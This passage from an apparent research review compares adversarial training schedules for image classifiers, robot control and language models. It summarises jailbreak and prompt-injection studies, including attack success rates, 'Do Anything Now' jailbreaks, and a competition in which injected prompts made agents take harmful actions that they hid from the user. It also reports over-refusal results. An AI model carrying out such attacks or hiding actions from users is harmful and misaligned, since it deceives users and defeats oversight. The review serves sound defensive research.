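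The ablation therefore shows that the curriculum and the rounding interact, but not why. Cai and colleagues propose that the curriculum teaches the model to handle weak attacks very well and rounding turns strong attacks into weak ones. Alternatively, the curriculum may leave the model easy to break, and rounding may stop the test attacks from finding inputs that break it. Rounding is applied when the model is in use, so it can be added after training. If Cai and colleagues did it that way, the 2.85% and the 65.93% come from the same network, one with rounding and one without.

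The rounding restricts an attacker less than it might seem to. Sixteen levels are about 17 apart on the usual scale of 255, so an attacker who may change a pixel value by 8 can't push it past the neighbouring level. But nearly every value is within 8 of a point where the rounding switches levels, so the attacker can choose between two levels for most of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. That allows an enormous number of combinations. Rounding can also turn a small change into a jump of 17, more than twice the original limit.

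Rounding disrupts the attacker's search for damaging inputs. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. A model with masked gradients can score well against gradient attacks even though the damaging inputs still exist.

*Defensive Quantization* (2019) gives a clear example of weak attacks in training masking gradients without any rounding. A network trained on one-step attacks scored 94.18% against a one-step attack on the network itself, but 51.65% against attacks built on a different network. The second attacker did far more damage despite having less access to the network, so the first must have been following a misleading gradient.

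A fair test of a defence that rounds its inputs needs an adaptive attack, which takes the rounding into account. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) describes the usual method for a different defence with a similar rounding layer. The attacker leaves the layer out when calculating the gradient, builds the attack on the rest of the network, and then runs it against the complete model. Cai and colleagues knew that other researchers had broken rounding when it was the only defence, but they did not include an attack of this kind. Their attacks built on other networks are a partial check because they don't need the target's gradients, but they are usually weaker.

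There seems to be no published adaptive re-test of Cai and colleagues' full method. The closest evidence comes from *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022), which rounds the internal features of adversarially trained classifiers and attacks them with a method that bypasses the rounding. Rounding changed accuracy by less than a point. For example, against attacks of the same size, a classifier trained with a pixel limit of 6 scored 62.0% without rounding and 62.1% to 62.4% with it, depending on where the rounding was applied. These classifiers were trained without a curriculum, and rounding features differs from rounding pixels. Still, if rounding adds so little once the attacker allows for it, most of Cai and colleagues' 23-point gain would disappear, so their 69.27% is weak evidence for starting with weak attacks.

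### Measuring the attack instead of counting steps

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, kept the idea of a curriculum but objected to using the number of steps as the measure of strength. A search with more steps can overshoot, and searches of equal length can end with attacks of very different quality. They proposed measuring how much the attacker has left to gain. If x₀ is the original image, x the attacked one, ε the pixel limit and g the gradient of the loss at x, the measure is

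c(x) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x − x₀, g⟩

The first term is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. It estimates how much the loss would rise if the attacker moved every pixel from its original value to the limit, in the most damaging direction. The second term estimates how much of that rise the attack has already achieved. When c is zero, no small allowed movement would raise the loss further. On CIFAR-10, attacks with a lower c did more damage, and the relation was roughly linear.

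Wang and colleagues first tested a weak start by replacing the strong attack with a one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs and leaving the rest of the run unchanged. The final model was more robust, and late in training the strong attack came closer to its maximum more often. They suggest that very hard examples at the start may stop a network from learning useful features. This test comes closer than any of the other image experiments to isolating the effect of attack order.

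Their full method, dynamic training, sets a target for c that starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to zero by epoch 100. Each attack stops once its c drops below the target, so early attacks are imprecise and later ones are nearly as damaging as the search can make them. Wang and colleagues prove that such training converges, under assumptions that include a well-behaved loss around each image. The proof applies to training that starts with weak attacks, but it is no reason to prefer a weak start, because its bound on the error shrinks as the attacks get more precise.

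### Stopping just past the boundary

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, attribute the problem to strong attacks going too far. A strong attack keeps raising the loss after the model has already mistaken a cat for a dog, so the network's internal representation of the cat ends up deep among those of dogs. The training update then has to separate classes that the attack has thoroughly mixed. In a two-class experiment, the attacked images of the two classes overlapped heavily in the network's later layers after a full 20-step search, but much less when the search stopped at the first mistake.

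Their method, friendly adversarial training, stops the search zero to three steps after the model first misclassifies the image. If the model never does, the search runs to its full length. The attacker therefore looks for one of the least damaging inputs that fool the model. Zhang and colleagues justify this with a bound on the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified. That share depends on whether a fooling input exists for each image, not on how confidently wrong the model is, so an input just past the decision boundary is enough to count as a failure.

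This makes the attacks stronger as the model improves, without a preset schedule. Early in training, a step or two will fool the model, but the search needs more steps as the model becomes more robust. Stopping early also saves computation. When the search ran more than two steps past the first mistake, accuracy on ordinary images kept falling while accuracy under attack levelled off.

The following results are for large networks of nearly the same design on CIFAR-10, and every test attack had a pixel limit of 8. The figures for the curriculum and dynamic training come from Wang and colleagues.

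| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | 20-step attack | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Curriculum by number of steps | 77.4% | 57.2% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Dynamic | 85.0% | 63.5% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Friendly, training limit 8 | 89.3% | 65.5% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, training limit 16 | 87.0% | 65.9% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

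The second row is an outside test of the curriculum. Wang and colleagues describe their version only as a rising number of steps, so they presumably left out the rounding. Their version barely changed accuracy against the 20-step attack, but lowered it by more than four points against C&W and by ten points on unaltered images. On a much smaller network, the same curriculum again made little difference against the 20-step attack but raised accuracy on unaltered images by six points, so its effect there isn't consistent.

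Dynamic training scored nearly three points higher than plain training against the 20-step attack, but only half a point higher against C&W. The gain also shrank when Wang and colleagues trained with smaller pixel limits. They expected this because the strongest attack is easier to find within a small limit and the model has less need to start with weak attacks.

At the standard limit, friendly training was no more robust than plain training against the two strong attacks, but it gained two points of ordinary accuracy and nine against the weak one-step attack. It became more robust only when the training limit was raised to 16, twice the limit in the tests. On a smaller network, plain training broke down at about that limit, while friendly training still worked. Weakening the attacker's search can therefore let a developer strengthen the attacker in another way, by allowing it a larger set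 of changes.

### Stopping the training early

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, suggest a simpler explanation for many reported improvements. Long training rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning, but they found that in adversarial training, accuracy under attack on new images peaks partway through the run and then falls, even as the model gets better at resisting attacks on its training images. They call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a model's error rate under attack rose from 43.2% at its best point, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the size of the training updates, to 51.4% at the end. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

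The remedy is early stopping, which means saving the model during training and keeping the best version. On one network, Rice and colleagues got an error rate of 46.9% when they chose the version using 1,000 held-back training images, and 46.7% when they chose it using the test images themselves. On a larger network, again choosing with the test images, they got an error rate of 42.3% with plain adversarial training. The best published error rate against the same 20-step attack for TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on ordinary and attacked images, was 43.4%, although many researchers regarded TRADES as a large advance. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, it overfitted too, and its error rate reached 50.6%. They also tried several standard cures for overfitting, but only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping did clearly better than early stopping alone,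 with an error rate of 40.2%.

An error rate of 42.3% is an accuracy of 57.7%, well above the 48.7% for dynamic training and the 49.9% for the better friendly model. The networks and test settings differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a gap of eight points. The plain model in the table, at 45.8%, seems to have trained past its best point. A curriculum may help partly by delaying this overfitting, since the model meets full-strength attacks only near the end and has less time to overfit to them. This is still a conjecture, because Rice and colleagues compared early stopping mainly with TRADES and did not test curricula.

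Early stopping also can't explain the gap in Cai and colleagues' table, because their plain CIFAR-10 results are close to the peak of their training curve. Friendly training combined with TRADES raised ordinary accuracy from 84.9% to 86.6%, while accuracy against the 20-step attack fell by only 0.6 points. Keeping the best version of a plainly trained model wouldn't necessarily give as good a balance.

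A later comparison suggests that any advantage in robustness is small. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of several strong attacks, of 53.51% for friendly training, 53.08% for TRADES and 44.04% for plain adversarial training. The 53.51% can hardly belong to the friendly model listed beside it, which scored only 49.86% against the weaker 20-step attack, so it probably comes from the version combined with TRADES. If so, stopping the attack early added less than half a point to TRADES, and a method without any curriculum did slightly better at 54.04%.

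### Raising an adversary's skill

The best results for a rising schedule come from reinforcement learning, where the attacker is a second agent. Reddi and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk, hop or balance while an adversary pushed them. A perfectly skilled adversary can knock an untrained robot over every time, which leaves the robot nothing to learn from. They therefore started the adversary at a high temperature, so that its pushes were close to random, and lowered the temperature towards zero.

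The robot's progress sets the pace. At each stage, the algorithm draws temperatures from a distribution p, then shifts p towards a target concentrated near zero. It solves

minimise D(p ‖ target), subject to E[J] ≥ ξ and D(p ‖ previous p) ≤ 0.5

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, J is the robot's score against the adversary and ξ is a minimum score. The first constraint stops the adversary from improving if that would push the robot's average score below ξ, and in practice the temperature sometimes goes back up after a bad stretch. The second prevents sudden jumps. Allowing larger jumps made the adversary change too quickly for the robot to adapt, while much smaller ones meant that it had not reached full skill by the end of training.

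Reddi and colleagues tested the finished robots on 15 control tasks. They measured performance by training a new adversary against each robot, and robustness by removing the adversary and varying physical properties such as mass and friction. The baseline was a robot trained without an adversary.

| Training | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully skilled adversary from the start | −5.7% | +10.1% |
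| Hand-set schedule for maximum force | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Automatic schedule for maximum force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Automatic schedule for temperature | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The third row uses the same automatic rule as the fourth but raises the force of the pushes instead of the adversary's skill. It did worse than having no schedule at all. Both versions start weak and become strong, so a gradual increase can't be enough on its own. One possible reason, which the experiments don't test, is that a skilled adversary attacks the same few vulnerabilities even when its pushes are weak, while a random one exposes the robot to many kinds of disturbance.

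The gain was clearest on tasks where an untrained agent rarely succeeds. In one, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. With a fully skilled adversary from the start, the robot settled on a poor strategy and never solved the maze. With the temperature schedule, it learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others, and it could withstand wind four times as strong as in training. However, a language model that has finished ordinary training can refuse many harmful requests before adversarial training begins, so it may have less need to start against a weak adversary.

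### Schedules for language models

Recent work on language models does use explicit schedules, but often to train the attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a method developed at Microsoft. An attacking model first learns to write a single message that gets a target to comply with a harmful request. It then moves on to conversations of up to five turns, where it sees each reply before writing its next message. The larger of the paper's two main attackers, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded on 79.5% of a set of harmful requests to GPT-4.1 in a single turn and 91.0% over several turns.

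To train a defender, Bullwinkel and colleagues pair Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with no added defence, with an attacker that has completed the single-turn stage, and update the two alternately. The defenders they report trained only against single-turn attacks, so none went through the move from one turn to several. But they did test an attacker that skipped its early training and started as an ordinary model. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three runs. The first three rows are attack success rates, and the last is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

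| Test | Attacker trained first | Attacker untrained at the start |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 7.1% ± 1.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 32.1% ± 16.9 |
| "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |
| XSTest requests answered | 95.6% ± 1.8 | 96.9% ± 1.0 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as evidence for their curriculum. The early stage does give the attacker a curriculum, but it gives the defender something close to the opposite, a capable attacker from the first update. Without that stage, the defender starts against a weak attacker that improves only during training, and the defender ends up easier to break. They explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones, so the defender soon wins almost every time. When nearly all attacks fail, the outcomes vary too little for the defender to learn what to change.

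This language model learned too little from weak attacks. Cai and colleagues set out to solve a different problem, in which strong attacks may overwhelm an image classifier. The result is tentative because the ranges over three runs overlap and the attacker in the better version also had more training in total.

Other schedules respond to the defender. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes training image-and-text models in rounds, with harder attacks generated for each round. Such a schedule changes the content of the attacks as well as their strength, so a gain could come from the new attacks rather than from their order. To separate the two, researchers would have to train identical copies of a defender on the same attacks, one in rising order of strength and one in shuffled order, with equal computing time. No language-model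 study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

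## The case for training against attackers like the real ones

Training against the strongest attacks can mean devoting most of the effort to inputs that attackers rarely send. A developer could instead train on attacks in roughly the proportions that the model will meet in use. Suppose plain rewordings make up 90% of the attacks on a chatbot and succeed 4% of the time, while optimised strings make up 0.1% and succeed 90% of the time. Halving the success rate of the rewordings would lower the overall success rate by 1.8 percentage points, while halving that of the strings would lower it by 0.045 points. If every successful attack does the same harm, halving the rewordings' success rate would prevent 40 times as much harm.

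A model trained against exotic attacks can also remain vulnerable to ordinary ones. R2D2 training, for example, stopped GCG's optimised strings but not persuasive rewrites.

### Threat models that fit no real attacker

In 2018, most research on defending image classifiers assumed an attacker who starts from a randomly chosen image and can change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers and asked which real attackers they fit (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018). A spammer can write any email that carries the advertisement. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to keep the fight watchable but can crop the picture or re-film a screen. A thief trying to get past a phone's face recognition can show the camera anything.

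"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make changes too small for a person to notice, and found none. The most common example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but a vandal could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag on it.

Gilmer and colleagues then attacked Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, which nobody had yet broken under the standard rules. They let the attacker change any pixel in the background, as long as the digit stayed readable, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, in a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the network.

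An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. In the test set attack, someone submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered photographs, while ordinary training could reduce that to 4.8%. The attack would therefore take about 8 tries on average against the hardened network and 21 against the ordinary one.

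Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this argument and would weigh the two kinds of error by how often attackers are present, since it is usually too optimistic to assume they never are and too pessimistic to assume they always are. If a defence lowers ordinary accuracy by c points and raises accuracy under attack by g points, it reduces total errors only when attacks make up more than c/(c + g) of all inputs. For the CIFAR-10 network, c is 7.9 and g is at most 45.8, so attacks would have to make up at least 15% of inputs. The paper includes a similar comparison in which one hardened model was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs, and another was never the best choice.

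Most of this criticism concerns what the attacker may change. A developer could accept it, limit the attacker to more realistic changes, and still train against the worst attack those changes allow. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for instance, combines a strong attacker with a realistic threat model. Only Goodfellow's point about frequency is a reason to move away from worst-case training.

Training against unrealistic attacks could still be useful if the protection carried over to real ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on classifiers for text, malware and the network traffic of botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. The researchers trained each classifier against attacks that needed little computation and ignored real-world constraints, then tested it with attacks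 that produced valid text, valid traffic or working programs.

Training on unrealistic attacks protected the botnet detector well, gave the text classifiers limited protection and did little or nothing for the malware detector. Generating more of them didn't close the gap. In the malware case, the unrealistic attacks moved the inputs less far than the realistic ones did, and in different directions. But one realistic malware attack took 45 seconds to produce, compared with 0.002 seconds for an unrealistic one, so a developer with a fixed budget could produce far fewer realistic attacks.

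### Sampling prompts that fit a harmful answer

Distributional Adversarial Training, by Hu and colleagues, is meant to cover more of natural language without needing people to write the attacks. A fixed list of harmful requests omits much of what people might write, and searching harder for the worst small change to each request doesn't fix that.

The extra prompts come from the diffusion language model that Hu and colleagues also used as an attack. Because this model can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, it can start with a harmful answer and work back to a prompt. An ordinary language model can't easily do this because it writes from left to right.

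The researchers took 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench's training set and sampled 1,000 candidate prompts for each. They ran every candidate on the model they wanted to protect, had an automated judge score the replies for harm, and kept the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour. They used the resulting 1,600 prompts as starting points for continuous adversarial training. The method combines natural-language prompts with a worst-case search around each one.

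A theorem supports the sampling step. Let R be the model's average worst-case loss over the true distribution of prompts that precede harmful answers, and R′ the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. Then

|R − R′| ≤ 2Mε

where M is a limit on the size of the loss and ε measures how far the diffusion model's prompts are from the true ones. For each harmful answer, take the set of prompts on whose probability the two distributions disagree most. The size of that disagreement is their total variation distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no prompts in common. ε is an upper limit on the average of this distance over harmful answers. The proof uses the fact that if a quantity stays between −M and M, its averages under two distributions differ by at most 2M times the distance between them.

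The bound is correct, but it offers little assurance about the training run. Any two numbers between −M and M differ by at most 2M, so the bound is informative only if ε is well below 1. Hu and colleagues do not measure ε. The bound also assumes that the harmful answers follow their true distribution, but the training used answers for 100 chosen behaviours. Clipping the loss would guarantee a finite M, but Hu and colleagues removed the loss thresholds that the earlier continuous method used.

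The theorem also doesn't cover the filter. Even if the diffusion model were perfect, so that ε was zero before filtering, keeping 16 prompts in 1,000 would leave roughly the most effective 1.6% of the distribution, which has a total variation distance of 0.984 from the whole. The bound on the gap would then be 1.97M, which is almost uninformative. The filter may help in practice, since it removes badly written or ineffective prompts, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

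Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark. In the table, "garbled" means an attack that tries 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of a request, and "diffusion" means prompts from a diffusion model. The first five numeric columns give the share of requests on which an attack succeeded.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Garbled | Diffusion | At least one attack | XSTest score | MMLU |
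|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no added defence | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Diffusion prompts, no vector attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| Distributional | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no added defence | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
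| Continuous | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Distributional | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

At least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests to the distributionally trained Llama, less than half the rate for MixAT, and the gap was larger on Qwen. The method needs its worst-case step, because without it the garbled requests succeeded 88% of the time (fourth row).

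However, nearly all of the advantage comes from the diffusion attack, which uses the same kind of generator that produced the training data. The table and a test with unaltered requests give bounds on the combined rate without the diffusion attack. On Llama, it would be between 8% and 18% for distributional training and between 13% and 17% for continuous training, so the two may be equally robust. On Qwen, distributional training would still beat continuous training, at 5% to 8% against 14% to 34%, but MixAT would be about as good, at 5% to 7%. Hu and colleagues say that failures on past-tense rewordings and translations motivated their work, but they test neither.

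The method made both models less helpful. On XSTest, Llama's score fell by about 20 points, the same as under continuous training, and Qwen's fell by 28. (These scores aren't comparable with those from Dékány and colleagues, who measured 98% for the same undefended Llama.) Llama's general knowledge was largely unaffected. Qwen's accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 86.2% to 81.6%, while continuous training lowered it by less than a point.

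Two further experiments examined the choice of prompts. In the first, increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, with little change in helpfulness. The second compared a model trained on the 16 most effective candidate prompts for each behaviour with one trained on the 16 least effective. At equal helpfulness, the first model resisted the diffusion attack 78% of the time and the second 39%. Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts have to come from the part of natural language that triggers harmful answers. But the same diffusion model wrote both sets of prompts, and the sets differed in how well they worked, so the result supports training on strong attacks at least as much as training on realistic ones.

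Ordinary text also differs from what real attackers write. The diffusion model favours prompts that would plausibly come before a harmful answer in ordinary text. Attackers use whatever works and copy it from one another, including encoded requests that hardly ever appear in ordinary text.

### Collecting real attacks

To match real attackers more closely, a developer needs records of what they do, and the logs of deployed chatbots are one source. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users had no instructions to break the model. The researchers took conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, ran the prompts on a lightly defended model, and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that produced harmful answers. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 prompts, then used GPT-4 to search the rest for these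 and new ones. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of a tactic, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct kinds.

The average prompt combined about six tactics, compared with fewer than five for PAIR's automated attacks and about two for prompts in existing safety-training sets. But the selection leaves out anyone who escaped the moderation filter and every attack that failed on the test model.

The researchers used these tactics to build a training set called WildJailbreak. Language models rewrote harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics to produce 82,728 jailbreaks. The set also contains 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, about 50,000 plain harmful requests, and about as many plain harmless ones. It is only partly a sample of real attacks, because it uses real users' tactics without matching how often those users chose each tactic or which ones they combined.

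Human red-teaming, in which people try to break a model on purpose, is another source of realistic attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to inject prompts into 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if it made the model take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, left no sign of it in the reply to the user.

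The attacks came from real people, but the conditions were easier than most attackers face. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues say their results don't show how often attacks occur in the real world. They also think a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

Outside researchers can train on only some of this material. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks on its own models, but published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on the open model Qwen and failed on every closed model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that produced 4,700 selected attacks, which the organisers planned to keep private for testing. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) released all the data from a contest in which people attacked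 an email assistant protected by several defences.

Large collections of jailbreak prompts may contain less variety than their size suggests. *SoK* (2025) pools 445,752 prompts from 48 sources, but some of those sources are automated attack methods. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) separates each harmful request from its wrapper, the surrounding text meant to make the model comply. It drew only 261 wrappers from two public collections and four encodings from earlier research. Its largest source of harmful requests was still WildJailbreak, which was by then more than two years old.

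### What training on real tactics achieved

*WildTeaming at Scale* fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples with the refusals removed, then repeated the training with different kinds of safety data added. The full WildJailbreak mixture supplied 200,000 examples. The first three columns below show attack success rates, and the last shows how often the model refused harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

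| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | WildJailbreak test attacks | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public sets | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all four parts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Plain requests only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
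| Jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The full set worked very well by these measures, with little loss of usefulness. The model's conversation score on MT-Bench rose from 5.84 to 6.29, while another measure of how well it followed instructions fell by 1.3 points. The 1.7% makes the protection look stronger than it is, because the test attacks came from the same process as the training data. The "Do Anything Now" prompts are a fairer test because users wrote them independently. The success rate of these prompts still fell from 66.0% to 14.0%.

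Wallace and colleagues object that sets of real attacks are too small, so a model soon overfits to their patterns and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. The second row of the table fits this objection. Training on the older public data, which included "Do Anything Now" prompts, more than halved the success of such prompts in testing. But it made almost no difference against the WildJailbreak attacks, and plain harmful requests became slightly more successful. The researchers suggest another cause. Much of the older data consisted of pairs of answers meant to show which was better, so even the preferred answer could be a poor example to imitate.

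The model in the fifth row, trained only on harmful jailbreaks, probably overfit in a different way, by learning to refuse anything written in WildJailbreak's style. It blocked 99% of new jailbreaks from the same source, but it refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes and was still vulnerable to "Do Anything Now" prompts. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training set removed most of the over-refusal and cut the success rate of "Do Anything Now" prompts from 44.3% to 16.0%. A realistic training set therefore seems to need ordinary users' requests as well as real attacks.

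More data helped too. In a smaller experiment, 2,000 safety examples made a large difference, but the model needed up to 60,000 to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts properly.

### Planning patrols around human attackers

Research on security games more directly compares planning for realistic attackers with planning for robustness. In these games, a defender has too few guards to protect every target and chooses the probability of guarding each one. The attacker sees those probabilities, but not where the guards will be that day, and picks a target. Airports and other agencies have used schedules based on such games.

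Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, compared a schedule built on a model of human choice with one called MATCH, which avoids predicting the attacker. MATCH assumes that the attacker will probably choose the best target. If the attacker instead picks a target that is worse for them by some amount, MATCH limits the defender's loss to a fixed multiple of that amount.

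The rival schedule uses the subjective utility quantal response model (SUQR). It predicts that an attacker will choose target t with a probability proportional to

exp(w₁xₜ + w₂Rₜ + w₃Pₜ)

where xₜ is the chance that a guard is there, Rₜ the attacker's reward for success and Pₜ the penalty for getting caught, which is a negative number. The researchers estimated the weights from 33 people playing ten games and got −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. With these weights, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points cuts the odds of an attack on that target by almost two thirds, while one extra point of reward raises them by 45%. The defender then chooses the guard probabilities that give the best average result against attackers who behave this way.

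In total, 547 people played 11,102 games. The main comparison used 22 sets of rewards and penalties, which the researchers chose so that the competing schedules would differ. The table counts the sets in which one schedule did better by a statistically significant margin.

| Attackers and game | SUQR better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
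| Online workers, 8 targets, improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

SUQR, the model of human behaviour, did better overall, even against serving and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, whose choices were not used to set its weights. A third schedule, built for a perfectly rational attacker, did worse than SUQR against these experts in all 22 cases, significantly in 19. On an older scale of rationality, which works like inverse temperature and puts a perfectly rational attacker at infinity, the experts scored 0.91 and the online workers 0.77.

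The improved version of MATCH in the second row used the same model of human preferences to tune its safeguards, which removed most of SUQR's advantage. A realistic model can therefore help a robust plan. The quality of the model also matters. MATCH beat an earlier model of human choice in a study with more than 100 sets of payoffs. That earlier model's predictions fitted the players' choices in only 8% of 100 test games, while SUQR's fitted in 51%.

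The advantage was less reliable when people played repeatedly. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had participants act as poachers over five rounds, with an average of 38 players for each schedule. The first round used a worst-case schedule. After each round, the researchers refitted their models to the attacks so far and set new patrols. In round two, every human model except the researchers' new one did significantly worse than keeping the worst-case schedule. In one version of the game, the defender's average score was −5.26 with an adapted form of SUQR and −0.18 with the worst-case schedule.

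Kar and colleagues attribute these losses to two problems. The poachers had seen only a narrow range of patrols, so their choices were weak evidence of how they would respond to others. They also learned from experience. After a success, 75% attacked a similar target in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. The new model, SHARP, accounts for both problems and did better than the other human models throughout. The adapted SUQR eventually overtook the worst-case schedule, but in one version of the game it needed all five rounds to recover its early losses, and in another it still had not recovered them by the end.

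These results carry over only partly to language models. The players acted separately and many chose poor targets, so a defender could gain by predicting their mistakes. People who attack language models share prompts and software, so a beginner can use the best attack an expert has found, which brings the typical attacker closer to the worst case. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

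The defender in these games also has a complete list of targets and a fixed number of guards, so protecting one target always leaves another more exposed. A developer has no complete list of attacks, and training against one attack can help against others, as training on WildJailbreak did against "Do Anything Now" prompts.

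## The case for training attacker and model together

A fixed set of training attacks gets easier as the model learns from it. Late in the run, the model may block nearly all of them, so training on them improves it little, and they may miss weaknesses that training has introduced. A fixed attacker has the same problem, because one that is too strong at the start may be too weak later. In co-training, the attacker's strength can change during the run because it learns alongside the model. When the model learns to block one kind of attack, the attacker gets more reward by trying another. This fits with two findings: MixAT got better results when it attacked the current model throughout training, and Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers become less effective once their targets are more capable than they are.

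### Alternating rounds

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an early example of this approach from Meta, trained an attacker and a target in turns, both starting from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The attacker first learned to write prompts similar to about 1,700 hand-written ones. In each round, it wrote new prompts modelled on earlier successful ones, the target answered them, and two automated graders scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker then trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target trained on the answers that had scored well on both measures. After four rounds, the rate of unsafe answers to adversarial prompts had fallen by up to 84.7%, with little change in helpfulness.

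By the last round, however, the target had adapted to the attacker's prompts, and its safety had almost stopped improving. The attacker learned only by imitating its own successes, which may have limited its ability to find different attacks. *MTSA* (2025) applied the multi-round approach to multi-turn conversations. Other recent methods replace imitation with reinforcement learning and update the attacker and target much more often.

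### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a single language model as both attacker and defender in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the model first rewrites a plain request as an attacker would. It is meant to make a harmful request look more innocent without changing the intent, and to make a harmless request look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The same model then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In each role, it writes out its reasoning before acting, and this reasoning is hidden from the other role.

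A separate classifier labels the rewritten request and the answer. The defender earns reward for a harmless answer, and also for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. The attacker's reward for the exchange is the negative of the defender's, which makes the game zero-sum. The attacker can therefore gain when the defender refuses a harmless request as well as when it gives a harmful answer, so refusing everything is a poor strategy for the defender. The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the original intent, and both roles earn one for using the right format.

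Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of this game. The reward r is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least zero for a safe one, including a bare refusal. The two sides then play

min over attackers of max over defenders of E[r(prompt, answer)]

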